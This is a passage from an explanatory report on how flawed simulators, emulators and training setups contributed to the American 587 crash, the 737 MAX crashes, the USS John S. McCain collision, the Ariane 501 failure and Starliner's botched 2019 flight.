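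American in turn blamed the sensitive rudder, and argued that Airbus should have warned airlines about it. In May 1997 another American A300-600, Flight 903, had stalled near Florida, and its crew used the rudder heavily while recovering. Airbus wrote in an internal memorandum that June that loads on the fin might have reached the ultimate design level. It asked for inspections, but its manuals still did not explain how little pedal movement would produce full rudder at high speed. Both companies lobbied hard during the investigation. According to RVS's *American Airlines Flight 587, A300-B4, In-Flight Break-up, New York, November 2001*, the NTSB's chairman complained publicly about the lobbying. Learmount, in *Accident investigation needs an atmosphere of calm to be effective*, suspected that the pressure had affected even the wording of the report's title.

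The training explains the first officer's first push on the pedals fairly well, and it may also explain why he kept pushing them. In the exercise, a small roll one way came before a huge roll the other way. On Flight 587, the wake rolled the aircraft to the left, and his own response then rolled it to the right. The NTSB suggested that he mistook this second roll for an effect of the wake and fought it.

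Some evidence suggests that the simulator may not explain why the pilot used the rudder. He had not used it in the first encounter, 15 seconds before. Other pilots had also used it, in 11 of 33 uncommanded upsets in a special study of NASA's reports. The Board said only that the simulator "could have" affected him, and because he died in the crash, nobody can establish more than that.

American later dropped the story about the heavy jet. Instructors now put the simulator into an upset, freeze it, discuss the situation and then hand over working controls. AIN (2007) reported that investigators wanted pilots to reserve the rudder for crosswind landings and engine failures. The NTSB also suggested that simulators without motion, or even simple computer displays, might suit this kind of training better because they were less likely to teach something false.

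### The trim wheel of the 737

The horizontal stabiliser on a Boeing 737 is the small wing at the tail. It tilts to set the trim, the balance at which the aircraft holds its attitude without any force on the control column. The column moves the elevators, which are hinged to the stabiliser's rear edge. An electric motor normally tilts the stabiliser by turning a long screw. Cables also connect the screw to two large wheels beside the pilots' knees. If the motor malfunctions, the pilots can switch it off, unfold a handle from a wheel and wind the stabiliser by hand.

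The trim wheel is harder to turn by hand at higher speeds and when the aircraft is further out of trim. The force of the air on a surface grows with the square of the airspeed, so, other things being equal, it is twice as great at 340 knots as at 240. If the stabiliser is pushing the nose down, the pilots have to pull the column back, which raises the elevators. The raised elevators add to the load on the screw, against the direction in which the pilots want to wind it. At high speed the wheel may become too stiff for one person or even two to turn. The pilots can relieve the load by easing the column forward and winding while the nose drops, but they need height to do this, which a crew just after take-off does not have.

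This mattered on the MAX because of MCAS, software that tilted the stabiliser to push the nose down when a sensor indicated the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. It relied on one sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly. False readings triggered it on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people on board.

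In May 2019 Boeing acknowledged that its 737 MAX simulators could not reproduce some flight conditions, and it corrected the software. The simulated trim wheel had been easier to turn at high speed than the real one. Boeing did not say when it first learned of the fault. In June 2019 it also corrected the wheel forces in simulators of the 737 NG, the generation before the MAX. That correction affected many more pilots, because airlines had flown the NG for two decades.

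### The decision against simulator training

Few pilots had used a MAX simulator, and Boeing had worked to avoid a simulator training requirement. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, documents this with company emails and contracts. In 2011 Boeing agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if pilots could not switch freely between the NG and the MAX. The committee estimated that a simulator requirement could have cost nearly $400 million for Southwest alone.

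In May 2015, the FAA group in Seattle that would set the training requirements expected computer-based lessons to be insufficient. It listed six new systems, not including MCAS, that might require more training. In March 2016, Boeing redesigned MCAS and gave it much more power over the aircraft, but the group did not learn of this until after the Lion Air crash. In August 2016, the FAA provisionally accepted computer-based training for pilots who already flew the NG.

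Boeing then discouraged airlines from asking for more training. Mark Forkner, its chief technical pilot for the 737, wrote in March 2017 that the company would confront any regulator who tried to require simulator training. That June he complained to a colleague that Lion Air might want it, and blamed the airline's "own stupidity". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blames management pressure as well as Forkner, and notes that his team received a company award a month after the FAA's decision.

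Boeing's supplier announced the delivery of its first full MAX simulator in November 2017, six months after airlines began carrying passengers in the aircraft. In January 2020 there were 34 in the world. American had one for its 4,200 Boeing 737 pilots, and Southwest had three for nearly 10,000 pilots. There were probably fewer simulators at the time of the crashes.

The Boeing 737 MAX simulators had many known faults. In February 2018 a Boeing employee counted 180 discrepancy reports on the one at London Gatwick. He asked a colleague whether he would put his family on an aircraft whose pilots had trained in a MAX simulator, and the colleague said no. In April another employee wrote that a simulator had pitched into a stall and that the team had been trying to fix this for more than six months. Staff complained that the schedule left no time to fix the faults.

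The number of reports does not show how serious each one was, and new simulators normally have some. Boeing said in January 2020 that the messages dated from early in the simulators' service and that all the simulators now worked effectively. That month it also reversed its position and recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites a *New York Times* report that Boeing did so after simulator tests in which pilots had not used the right procedures in emergencies. In November 2020, the FAA made such training a condition of the aircraft's return to service.

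### Did the faulty wheel affect either crew?

The Lion Air crew did not switch off the electric trim, so they did not try to wind the stabiliser by hand and did not act on anything a simulator had taught them about the force on the wheel. The captain held the aircraft for several minutes by trimming against MCAS with the switches on his control column.

The Ethiopian crew switched off the motor. At about 340 knots, the captain asked the first officer to trim by hand, and the first officer said it was not working. They later turned the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. An accurate simulator could in principle have helped, because a crew that expected a stiff wheel would have had more reason to slow down and to use the electric trim to restore the balance before switching off the motor. The FAA's emergency instructions after the Lion Air crash included this use of the electric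 trim, but no warning that the wheel might otherwise be immovable.

The simulator could have misled the pilots, though, only if they had practised winding the trim wheel at high speed, badly out of trim, in a simulator with the fault. No public evidence shows that either pilot had done this. Ethiopian Airlines owned one of the few MAX simulators, but said it was not designed to reproduce an MCAS failure. Because MAX simulators were scarce, most crews had probably not experienced the problem that the May correction addressed.

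The NG simulators are a more plausible source of negative training, since pilots moving to the MAX had normally trained in them. But pilots could have learned the wrong force there only if they had turned the trim wheel at the same unusual combination of speed and trim. A pilot who had never done so would have been untrained, not wrongly trained. On the available evidence, lack of training is a better explanation than negative training, and both matter less than a system that repeatedly pushed the nose down based on readings from a single sensor.

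### Pilot messages from 2016

A simulator's faults can also confuse the people developing the aircraft. In November 2016 Forkner told a colleague by instant message that MCAS was now active at low speeds and was "running rampant" in the simulator. He described levelling off at about 4,000 feet and 230 knots while the aircraft kept trimming itself. He added that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. When Congress received the messages in October 2019, many readers took them as proof that Boeing had known of dangerous behaviour two years before the first crash.

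Forkner's lawyer said the simulator program had not been working properly. Boeing relayed that explanation and noted that the simulator was still undergoing tests. Federal prosecutors charged Forkner in 2021 with deceiving the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted him in March 2022, but the verdict did not settle what had happened in the simulator.

The messages describe MCAS as active at low speeds and trimming constantly, which may have separate explanations. The redesign of March 2016 had extended MCAS to low speeds, so in that respect the simulator matched the planned aircraft. But in ordinary level flight the wing meets the air at a shallow angle, and MCAS should have stayed inactive unless it received a false reading. The simulator may have calculated the angle wrongly, or its copy of the MCAS software may have had an error. Either would make the constant trimming a fault of the simulator.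 Recorded sensor values could show whether either error occurred, but the messages contain none.

Even if the simulator was at fault, the episode should have led somebody to ask what MCAS would do on the aircraft if a sensor failed in flight. People who work with an unfinished simulator get used to blaming it for strange behaviour, and here that explanation was reasonable enough that nobody looked further.

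### How regulators qualify a flight simulator

US airlines may use a full flight simulator for required training only if the FAA has qualified it under 14 CFR Part 60, which ranks simulators from Level A to Level D, the most demanding. Part 60 is far more detailed than the nuclear simulator rule. The operator submits a qualification test guide that compares the simulator's results on several dozen manoeuvres with data from the real aircraft, mostly recorded in flight. Each test has a tolerance. The force needed to move a rudder pedal, for instance, must be within 5 pounds or 10% of the value measured in the aircraft. Pilots then fly the simulator and judge whether it handles like the aircraft.

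Operators repeat the tests in instalments through the year, and the FAA normally returns every 12 months. Operators must also log discrepancies and tell the FAA when they learn that a manufacturer has revised data that could affect the simulator's handling. The reporting requirement is meant to keep the simulator from drifting away from the aircraft, but it applies only after someone has noticed that the data need revising.

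The European system is similar. Operators need a qualification certificate under the EU's aircrew regulation, and the technical standard, CS-FSTD(A), also uses flight-test data, tolerances and the four levels. In 2020 EASA proposed giving each device a "capability signature", with separate ratings for features such as the flight controls and the motion system. An airline could then match a simulator to a training task more closely than a single letter allows.

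A simulator can pass its qualification tests and still reproduce a control incorrectly, because the tests cover only some of the control's behaviour. Part 60 requires a check of the pedals' force and travel on the ground, where the A300-600's speed-dependent stop does not limit that travel. For trim, the standard tests cover whether the indicator matches the stabiliser's position and how fast the stabiliser moves, but not the force needed to turn a 737's trim wheel at 340 knots. American Airlines' simulator had its annual FAA evaluation two months before Flight 587 crashed, under earlier but similar guidance. Another evaluation in January 2002 found nothing related to the accident.

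The tests did not cover the upset exercises. The NTSB found that aircraft manufacturers had supplied no flight-test data for such extreme attitudes, so the FAA could not check whether simulators reproduced them. The FAA left each airline to decide whether its simulator was good enough. American's head of simulator engineering testified that the exercises had stayed within valid data and that the airline had not altered the manufacturers' aerodynamic tables. This testimony and the NTSB's finding may both be true, since such tables can include wind-tunnel results and calculations that nobody has confirmed in flight. Switching the controls off during an exercise was a separate flaw, which accurate tables could not have fixed.

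Flight data stop short mainly because collecting more would be dangerous. No test pilot will reverse the rudder at 250 knots until the fin is close to breaking. Deep stalls can be unrecoverable, and they vary from one attempt to the next, so a single recording is a poor standard. Manufacturers also measure mainly what certification requires. For the rudder, the rules at the time covered one full push followed by a return to steady flight, so Airbus had no regulatory reason to study alternating inputs. Its chief test pilot warned colleagues in 1997 that simulators were "particularly inaccurate for large sideslip angles".

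Regulators have since extended the tests. Amendments to Part 60 that took effect in May 2016 set standards for simulating full stalls, upsets, icing and gusty crosswinds. Older simulators that airlines used for this training had to meet the standards from March 2019. The instructor must be able to see whether the simulated aircraft has left the range of conditions supported by data. Under the amendments, weakening the simulated controls to produce an upset, as American's exercise did, is generally unacceptable except to reposition the simulator while the pilot is not flying. Europe added comparable requirements for stalls and upsets in 2018.

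These rules do not require flight-test data for everything beyond the stall. The simulator's model must extend at least 10 degrees past the wing's stall angle, but its builders may base that part on wind-tunnel tests and engineering judgement. A pilot with suitable experience then assesses whether the result is representative. Few pilots have stalled a large airliner, and those who have may know only one type, so the assessment depends on a few people's memory of how the aircraft felt.

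## Sailors trained on another ship's steering controls (USS John S. McCain, 2017)

On 21 August 2017, the US Navy destroyer John S. McCain turned into the path of the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait. The collision killed ten sailors and injured 48. Some of the sailors aboard McCain had transferred from the cruiser USS Antietam, which had different steering controls. They had trained on a real warship, whereas the operators at River Bend and the first officer of Flight 587 had practised on imperfect copies. McCain's own crew also understood the controls poorly, so the transfers explain only part of the accident.

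### A console whose controls could move

About a year before the collision, technicians replaced the destroyer's traditional steering controls with touchscreens. The new equipment, the Integrated Bridge and Navigation System, also combined radar and chart information. It would save money by letting fewer sailors steer the ship, according to a ProPublica investigation that gCaptain republished.

Two sailors could sit side by side at the main console. The helmsman steered and the lee helmsman controlled the speed, though one person at the helm could do both jobs. The crew could also transfer steering to two other stations or to aft steering, a backup position near the stern. The ship had a port (left) and a starboard (right) propeller, each with its own throttle. A setting called ganging linked the throttles so that one movement changed both.

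*HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, Soule's digest of the official investigations, explains the difference between two of the steering system's modes. In computer-assisted manual mode, which the written procedures called normal, steering could move from one station to another only after sailors at both stations acted. In backup manual mode, a sailor at any station could take the steering alone. The captain preferred backup manual because he believed it gave a more direct link between the console and the steering gear. Captains of other ships had told him they preferred it too, and crews of similar ships commonly used it.

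### The minutes before the collision

At 4:36 a.m. the captain ordered the ship into backup manual mode. By 5:19 it was moving at nearly 19 knots among other vessels, and he saw that the sailor at the helm was struggling to hold course and adjust the throttles at the same time. He ordered the team to keep steering at the helm and move speed control to the lee helm. Nobody had discussed dividing the work this way at the previous day's briefing.

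The times and headings below come from the US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*, completed in October 2017.

| Time | Event | Heading |
|---|---|---|
| 05:20:39 | Steering passes to the lee helm, and the rudder moves to the centre | About 230° |
| 05:21:00 | The helmsman reports that he has lost steering | 229° |
| 05:22:07 | The port propeller slows, but the starboard one does not | 216° |
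| 05:23:01 | Aft steering takes control | 194° |
| 05:23:24 | The lee helmsman matches the throttles | 183° |
| 05:23:44 | Right rudder has almost stopped the turn | 177° |

The tanker's bow struck 14 seconds after the last of these events.

The first transfer moved the steering by mistake, as the captain had wanted to move only the speed control. The helmsman had been holding the rudder a few degrees to the right to counter the current. When the rudder centred, the ship began to turn left, and he could not correct it because the steering was now controlled from the seat beside him. The officers sent sailors to aft steering and had the crew switch to the spare steering units, but the switch could not help because the original units had not failed.

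The crew then caused a second problem, with the propellers. The lee helmsman took over the port throttle at 05:20:47 and the starboard one more than a minute later, but he did not gang them (link them so that they moved together). When the captain ordered the ship to slow to 10 knots, only the port propeller slowed. The faster starboard propeller pushed the bow further left, and the rate of turn rose from 0.25 to 0.5 degrees a second in about a minute. The executive officer, the second in command, noticed that the ship was not slowing fast enough, so the captain ordered 5 knots, but nobody recognised that the propellers were turning at different speeds.

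Aft steering took control twice, and the helm briefly regained it in between. The sailor in aft steering had not checked the rudder setting on his console, which was 33 degrees left. According to Soule's digest, the NTSB concluded that the second takeover pushed the ship briefly but significantly to the left. It also concluded that this push, the apparent loss of steering and the unmatched propellers together brought the destroyer in front of the tanker.

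The emergency procedure for lost steering began with pressing a button that overrides the computer and returns the system to manual control. The helmsman did not press it because he thought it would send the steering to the stern. The officer of the deck, who was in charge of the ship's safety, skipped the step because she believed the steering was already in backup manual mode. It had been, but the mistaken transfer had also switched the system to computer-assisted mode, according to the NTSB's account of the video footage, which Professional Mariner quotes.

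### What the sailors from Antietam had learned

Three members of the bridge team were on temporary assignment from Antietam, which was under repair, to gain the time at sea they needed for their qualifications. They were the junior officer of the deck, the boatswain's mate of the watch (a supervisor on the bridge) and the sailor who became the lee helmsman. According to Following Seas' *Monday Minute* (2017), a summary of the Navy's review, McCain's watch list showed the first two as qualified from the day they reported aboard. Neither went through requalification. The lee helmsman qualified on McCain within a few weeks.

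Antietam did not have the touchscreen system. The Navy called the differences between the two ships' steering controls "significant" and the training to bridge them inadequate. Navy Times' *Sailors driving the McCain were not qualified to be on watch* (2017) reported that the borrowed sailors had never officially qualified on McCain's equipment and had received no training on it. This overstates the case for the lee helmsman, who completed the ship's qualification programme eight weeks before the collision. But that programme did not require him to show that he could move steering or engine control between stations, which he was trying to do when the trouble began.

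It is still unclear who transferred control of the steering. The lee helmsman and the boatswain's mate both told investigators that they had been trying to transfer the throttles. Both had come from Antietam, which is the strongest reason to think that their move between ships mattered. But each had been aboard McCain for about three months, and neither investigation showed that they were repeating an action that would have been right on Antietam. As with the 737's trim wheel, the evidence points more to missing training than to negative training.

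McCain's permanent crew also misunderstood the controls, so a bridge team without anyone from Antietam could have made the same mistakes. The helmsman, who had joined the Navy only that February and had learned on McCain, did not know what the emergency button did. He told ProPublica that he had no idea what many of the functions on the screen were for. The senior officer responsible for training standards on the console did not understand how to transfer steering. TechSpot's *The US Navy is replacing touchscreen controls with mechanical versions* quotes the NTSB, which took these misunderstandings as a sign of "a more fundamental issue" with training and qualification.

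The older members of the permanent crew may also have had a mismatch between their experience and the system in use. They had worked with the controls that the touchscreens replaced, and that experience did not cover the new menus. The captain, who had served for 19 years, also found the system troublesome almost from the start.

### How the two investigations ranked the causes

The Navy mainly emphasised the actions of the people aboard. It attributed many of the decisions behind the collision to the captain's poor judgement, but said no single person was fully responsible. Against the advice of three of his officers, he had postponed calling the sea and anchor detail, a larger team with specialised ship-handling qualifications, until 6 a.m. If he had called it early enough, a master helmsman and a qualified lee helmsman would have been at the console before the ship entered the busiest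 water. The Navy judged that a collision would then have been unlikely.

The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* identifies the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate operating procedures on the bridge. The board listed two contributing factors: the bridge team's loss of awareness and failure to follow the emergency procedure, and the use of backup manual mode.

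Unlike the Navy's collision report, the NTSB also criticised the design of the console. It called the separate transfer of each propeller's throttle "unnecessarily complex", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy putting physical throttles on destroyers*, and concluded that the touchscreens had made the crew's errors more likely. A sailor with his hands on two levers can feel that they are in different positions, but a touchscreen gives no such feedback. The propeller displays did show this information, though, and investigators who visited a similar destroyer could see them from almost anywhere on the bridge.

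The written procedures had gaps in the areas where the crew made mistakes. According to the NTSB's report, as cited by Soule, the operating procedures did not explain how to transfer engine control between bridge stations or how to gang the throttles, and they did not warn that some actions unlink the throttles automatically. The technical manual did not explain what the "ganged" indicator on the screen meant. Reading these documents could not have made up for the inexperience of the sailors from Antietam or anyone else on board.

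The effect of fatigue is harder to judge. The 14 people on the bridge averaged about five hours of rest in the previous 24, and some got much less. The NTSB criticised the Navy for having no programme to manage fatigue. The Navy's report had a separate finding on fatigue for the destroyer Fitzgerald, which had collided with a container ship two months earlier, but not for McCain. Lack of sleep may also have affected the crew indirectly. According to Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*, the captain had delayed the sea and anchor detail to let the crew rest longer.

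Of all these factors, the steering mode has the clearest link to the first error. In computer-assisted mode, a second sailor would have had to take part in the transfer, so one person's mistake at the screen would probably not have shifted steering control to another station. Better training would have helped most after that error, when someone needed to check which station had control. The whole crew needed that training, and three people needed it more urgently because they had trained on Antietam's different console.

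### Why a qualification did not carry over

A qualification, like the test scores described at the start of this report, applies to the configuration on which the person earned it. The Navy qualifies sailors for a watch station, such as helmsman or lee helmsman, and these titles stay the same from ship to ship even though the consoles differ. A sailor can therefore learn Antietam's controls perfectly, arrive on McCain with a valid qualification and still not know how to use its controls. This can happen without any error in the original training, and more practice on Antietam would not reveal the problem.

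Ordinary work on the second ship may not reveal the difference either. Holding a course is probably much the same task on both consoles, and a newcomer could do it well for weeks. The difference shows when someone has to transfer control between stations, just as the leaking valves at River Bend affected the water level only after they closed. Watching a borrowed sailor steer competently therefore gives a captain very little evidence about whether the sailor can transfer control.

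Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Steering Casualties* warns that the Navy uses more than 20 different control consoles, so a master helmsman on one ship is not automatically one on another, even in the same class. ProPublica's *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls* adds that the hardware and software of McCain's system varied between ships. One reason for the variation is that no Navy specification covered bridge design, so shipbuilders had a large say in it, as Rear Admiral Bill Galinis told an engineering symposium in 2019.

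The Safety Command's examples also show that crews can lose track of which station has steering control even when they haven't changed ships. In one, a crew leaving port thought the steering had failed, but control was still at the aft station after the previous day's rudder checks. The sailor there tried to take control and instead sent it back to the bridge. The crew needed up to 20 minutes to identify the error.

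### Physical throttles and a common system

Crews the Navy surveyed after the collision overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. In August 2019 the Navy announced that it would install physical throttles on all Arleigh Burke-class destroyers with the touchscreen system, according to USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles, After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019). A reporter interviewed in Marketplace's *For US Navy destroyers, old controls might be safer than new tech* (2019) put the number at about 60 ships. The Navy planned the first installation, on USS Ramage, for summer 2020.

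The levers supplement the touchscreens. Anyone on the bridge can see when the levers are misaligned, and a mechanical lock can hold them together. They directly address the problem of unmatched propellers, but they do not stop a sailor from transferring steering control to the wrong station. To address that error, the NTSB recommended wider use of the computer-assisted modes, according to WorkBoat's *NTSB releases report on Navy destroyer John S McCain*. gCaptain's *NTSB Points to Navy Failures in John S. McCain Accident Report* (2019) noted that the NTSB also asked the Navy to make sailors demonstrate their proficiency. The Navy has since introduced watch schedules that let crews sleep at regular times.

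The installation has taken years. In May 2020 the Navy ordered more bridge systems and throttle kits under a contract change worth $27.4 million, according to Army Recognition's *Northrop Grumman to procure integrated bridge and navigation systems* (2020). Crews from two destroyers trained on the throttles in Philadelphia in November 2022. Sullivan reported in *NSWCPD Hosts Steering and Propulsion Control System Physical Throttle Training Summit* (2023) that sailors from Fitzgerald followed in May 2023 and that their ship was due to receive the new version in 2024. There appears to be no public count of destroyers with the levers in 2026.

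The Navy has begun to reduce the variety of consoles. In 2019 its engineers were looking at layouts within each class, including whether the heading appears in the same place on every screen, but they were not aiming for one design across the fleet. *First Group of DDG-51 Arleigh Burke-class Guided-Missile Destroyer Sailors* (Ell, 2025) describes a later project that goes further, with common control software that the Navy first developed for aircraft carriers. USS Delbert D. Black is the first destroyer to receive the software.

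For now, the new system adds another version to the class, because the Navy still supports two older ones. Before the installation, Delbert D. Black's sailors trained on a mock-up of a destroyer's bridge with the same hardware and software they would have on board. This prepares them for their own ship, but they will need to train again if the Navy lends them to a destroyer with one of the older systems.

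## Flight software tested against stand-ins for the real hardware (Ariane 501 and Starliner)

Software that worked on one rocket can fail when engineers move it to another. Before launch, they can test it only on the ground, with substitutes for some or all of the spacecraft.

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the real device runs its real software while a simulator supplies the signals the device would receive in flight. The test is closed-loop if the simulator reacts to the device's commands, so that a commanded turn changes the next sensor reading, and open-loop if the inputs are fixed in advance. When the real device is not part of the test, engineers use an emulator or a simpler software model in its place. An end-to-end test runs a whole mission, or a whole leg of it, without a break.

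The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up in 1996 because of an error that a test with its real guidance unit could have revealed. In 2019 Boeing's Starliner capsule failed to reach the International Space Station because its clock was wrong. While the capsule was in orbit, engineers found a second software error that could have damaged its heat shield.

### The loss of Ariane 5 Flight 501

Ariane 501 took off from Kourou, in French Guiana, on 4 June 1996. It flew normally for about 30 seconds, then swerved, broke up and exploded about 4 km above the ground. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the report of an inquiry board set up by the European and French space agencies, traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement.

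The unit contains gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own computer. It sends its results to the main computer, which steers the rocket by swivelling the engine nozzles. Ariane 5 carried two of these units, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. Their design was almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

Before launch, the unit has to determine which way is down and which way is north. The alignment program assumes that the rocket is standing still, so its results are meaningless after lift-off. On Ariane 4, the program kept running for about 40 seconds into the flight so that launch crews could quickly restart a countdown that had stopped in its last seconds, without repeating a normal alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets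 would have the same software.

The program calculated a number called the "horizontal bias", which was related to the horizontal speed that the unit sensed. The computer calculated it as a 64-bit floating-point number, a format that can hold very large values, and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. On Ariane 4 the value stayed well within this range. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast, and the value went outside the range after about 30 seconds of flight.

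Engineers had considered this kind of error when they wrote the software. They found seven variables whose conversion could fail, and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, including the horizontal bias, because they wanted to use no more than 80% of the computer's capacity and believed that these values were physically limited or far from the limit. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked this against trajectory data.

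The specification required the unit's processor to shut down after any software error of this kind. Shutting down is reasonable when a part breaks at random, because the spare unit can take over. But the spare ran the same software on the same flight, and it had shut down 0.05 seconds before the active unit. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer processed as flight data. The main computer swung the nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket broke apart under the force of the air.

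### Why the Ariane tests missed the error

The project tested the flight control system in stages, each meant to check what the previous one could not. The first stage tested the inertial unit alone, under environmental conditions harsher than those expected on Ariane 5, but did not simulate the new rocket's countdown and trajectory. A ground test could have done so by rotating the gyroscopes on a turntable and replacing the accelerometers' output with artificial signals. The board concluded that such a test would have exposed the fault.

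Nobody ran the test because the unit's specification did not mention the Ariane 5 trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out. The reference system was now Ariane 5, but the specification that defined the unit's tests still suited Ariane 4.

The other main opportunity came at a facility where engineers simulated complete flights in closed loop, including flights with equipment failures. The facility had many of the rocket's real devices, but software modules replaced both inertial units. Engineers connected the real unit only for some open-loop tests of its wiring and data link.

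The project originally planned to include the real unit and feed it artificial sensor signals. It dropped this plan in 1992 and gave four reasons.

| Reason given in 1992 | How it bears on the fault |
|---|---|
| The unit should count as fully qualified from the tests on its own | Those tests did not include the Ariane 5 trajectory |
| The artificial signals would be too imprecise for testing navigation accuracy | Engineers could demonstrate the accuracy separately, by analysis and computer simulation |
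| Engineers can simulate failures only with a model, since real equipment will not fail on request | They could have used the model for those runs and the real unit for others |
| The unit works in steps of 1 millisecond and the simulation in steps of 6, which complicates the connection and may reduce precision | A small loss of precision would hardly have hidden a value that grew so much faster than on Ariane 4 |

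The board accepted these arguments as technically valid but said a system test must also show whether the whole system works for its particular application. In its view, including the real unit would have been better, even at some loss of accuracy. It saw a "definite risk" in relying on the unit's own qualification or its record with Ariane 4.

After the accident, engineers ran the unit's software on a computer with trajectory data from the flight, and the same failure occurred. The error was therefore easy to reproduce with realistic inputs. The board was slightly more cautious about the complete flight simulations, writing that the failure "could have been detected" if they had included the unit.

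The Lions report makes 14 recommendations. The board wanted the alignment program switched off at lift-off and trajectory data included in specifications and test requirements. It asked for complete closed-loop tests before any mission, with as much real equipment as technically feasible. It also told the project to identify the assumptions in its code about incoming values. The project had presumed that software was correct until it was shown to be faulty, and the board told it to treat software as faulty until the best available methods showed it to be correct.

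### Starliner's wrong clock

NASA pays Boeing and SpaceX to develop spacecraft that carry astronauts to the space station. Boeing first launched Starliner, without a crew, on 20 December 2019 on a United Launch Alliance (ULA) Atlas V rocket. The rocket left the capsule on a path that would have taken it back into the atmosphere. An engine burn 31 minutes into the flight should have put the capsule into orbit (Burghardt, 2020, *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation*).

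The software timed this burn with a clock that counts from lift-off. Starliner had to copy the time from the rocket's computer late in the countdown, when the rocket sets the correct value. A coding error made Starliner copy it too early, so its clock was wrong by about 11 hours. According to that clock, the time for the burn had passed long before the capsule separated from the rocket, so the engines did not fire.

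*Automated Software for Crewed Spacecraft* (Dempsey, Van Cise and colleagues, 2020) describes what happened next from the point of view of NASA's flight directors. Controllers in Houston sent commands for a manual burn, but the radio link kept dropping out. They could not fully synchronise the program that points the capsule with the one that moves it, and the thrusters fired while the capsule faced the wrong way. Starliner reached a stable orbit but no longer had enough propellant to dock with the station. It landed in New Mexico two days later.

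Boeing and ULA had tested the launch together with real equipment. Boeing sent avionics boxes containing Starliner's flight software to ULA in Denver, according to Aerospace America's *Complete findings from NASA-Boeing review coming next week*. But the joint simulations ended when the capsule separated from the rocket. John Mulholland, Boeing's Starliner programme manager, told reporters in February 2020 that the simulations would have revealed the error if they had continued through the first burn. He said the team had not recognised how sensitive the mission was to the elapsed time, as reported in Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems*.

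Boeing tested the later parts of the mission separately. A test that begins after separation needs a starting value for the clock, and if engineers enter the correct time, they cannot discover that the capsule would have obtained the wrong one. The public accounts do not explain how Boeing set the clock in these tests, but any test in segments has this weakness. The starting conditions of each segment stand in for the results of the previous one, and engineers usually choose them by assuming that everything has gone well so far.

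### The missing thruster map

After the missed burn, Boeing's engineers searched the software for other errors and found one that affected the preparations for landing. Shortly before re-entry, the crew capsule separates from the service module, which holds engines and propellant and burns up in the atmosphere. The service module then fires its thrusters to move clear of the capsule. Its propulsion controller needs a "jet map", which identifies the thrusters and valves. It uses one map while the two parts are joined and another after they separate.

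Boeing had taken the controller's design from another programme. The interface control documents, which define how parts of a spacecraft work together, should have led the team to include both maps, but Mulholland said the team had picked up only the map for the joined spacecraft, SpaceNews reported. With the wrong map, the service module could have struck the capsule and damaged its heat shield.

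When Boeing ran the qualification test of this software, the real controller was in New Mexico for test firings of the service module's thrusters, so Boeing used an emulator instead. The emulator also lacked the correct jet map, and the test did not reveal the error. By the time of the flight, the controller was back in the laboratory. Engineers repeated the sequence with it, identified the problem, and sent corrected software to the capsule about three hours before landing.

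The real controller exposed the error in the same sequence, which is good evidence that the emulator had hidden it. The comparison isn't perfect, because by then the engineers were also looking for mistakes.

Accounts differ on what the emulator replaced. The Nation Thailand's *Boeing admits it failed to test the Starliner spacecraft adequately* describes a computer system that mimicked the service module and was programmed with the wrong thruster configuration. Mulholland more specifically named the propulsion controller. The public accounts also do not make clear whether the emulator lacked the second map or had some other mapping error.

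### How software and stand-in can be wrong together

People build a stand-in from what they believe about the real system, and they often write the software from the same belief. If the belief is wrong, both contain the same error. In the lane-keeping example from the start of this report, an engineer who believes that b = 1 uses this value to choose the controller and to build the simulator, so the test doesn't check whether b = 1 in the real system.

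Suppose, for illustration, that an engineer reading a set of documents overlooks a certain requirement one time in 20. If one engineer writes the software, another builds the emulator, and they read the documents independently, both will overlook the requirement only one time in 400. When just one of them overlooks it, the software and the emulator disagree and the test reveals a problem. But if both work from the same summary, both will leave out the requirement whenever the summary's author overlooked it. That happens one time in 20, so an undetected error is 20 times as likely.

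The Starliner emulator probably went wrong in this way, although Boeing has not said which documents its builders used. In the Ariane project, engineers shared the belief that the inertial unit was already proven. That belief influenced both the specification, which omitted the new trajectory, and the flight simulations, which used a software model in place of the unit. Engineers could make the model fail, but only in ways they had thought of. The spare unit offered no protection because it ran a copy of the same software, with the same error.

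Real hardware can break this agreement because its behavior doesn't depend on what the test engineers believe. If the hardware is available only some of the time, engineers can still use it to check that the emulator behaves the same way. The clock error is different because the joint simulations already included real avionics. In that case, the mistaken belief that the clock was unimportant affected the decision about when to stop the test.

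### The review and Boeing's defence

A joint NASA and Boeing team investigated the flight. In March 2020 it listed 61 actions to correct the two software errors and their causes. By July it had added 19 recommendations about the radio problems, which made 80 in total. NASA did not publish the full list because it contained proprietary information, but Burghardt gives the number in each category:

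| Subject | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Testing and simulation | 21 |
| Software requirements | 10 |
| Processes and operations, including wider participation in reviews | 35 |
| Software corrections | 7 |
| Hardware changes and recording of knowledge | 7 |

The team called for an end-to-end test before every flight. In its March summary, NASA also asked for emulators "similar enough to the actual flight system to adequately uncover issues". This criterion is hard to apply, because engineers who did not know about the second jet map would have considered their emulator similar enough. Mulholland announced a rule that is easier to check, under which Boeing would specify exactly what hardware had to be in the laboratory for each test and would not run a qualification test without it.

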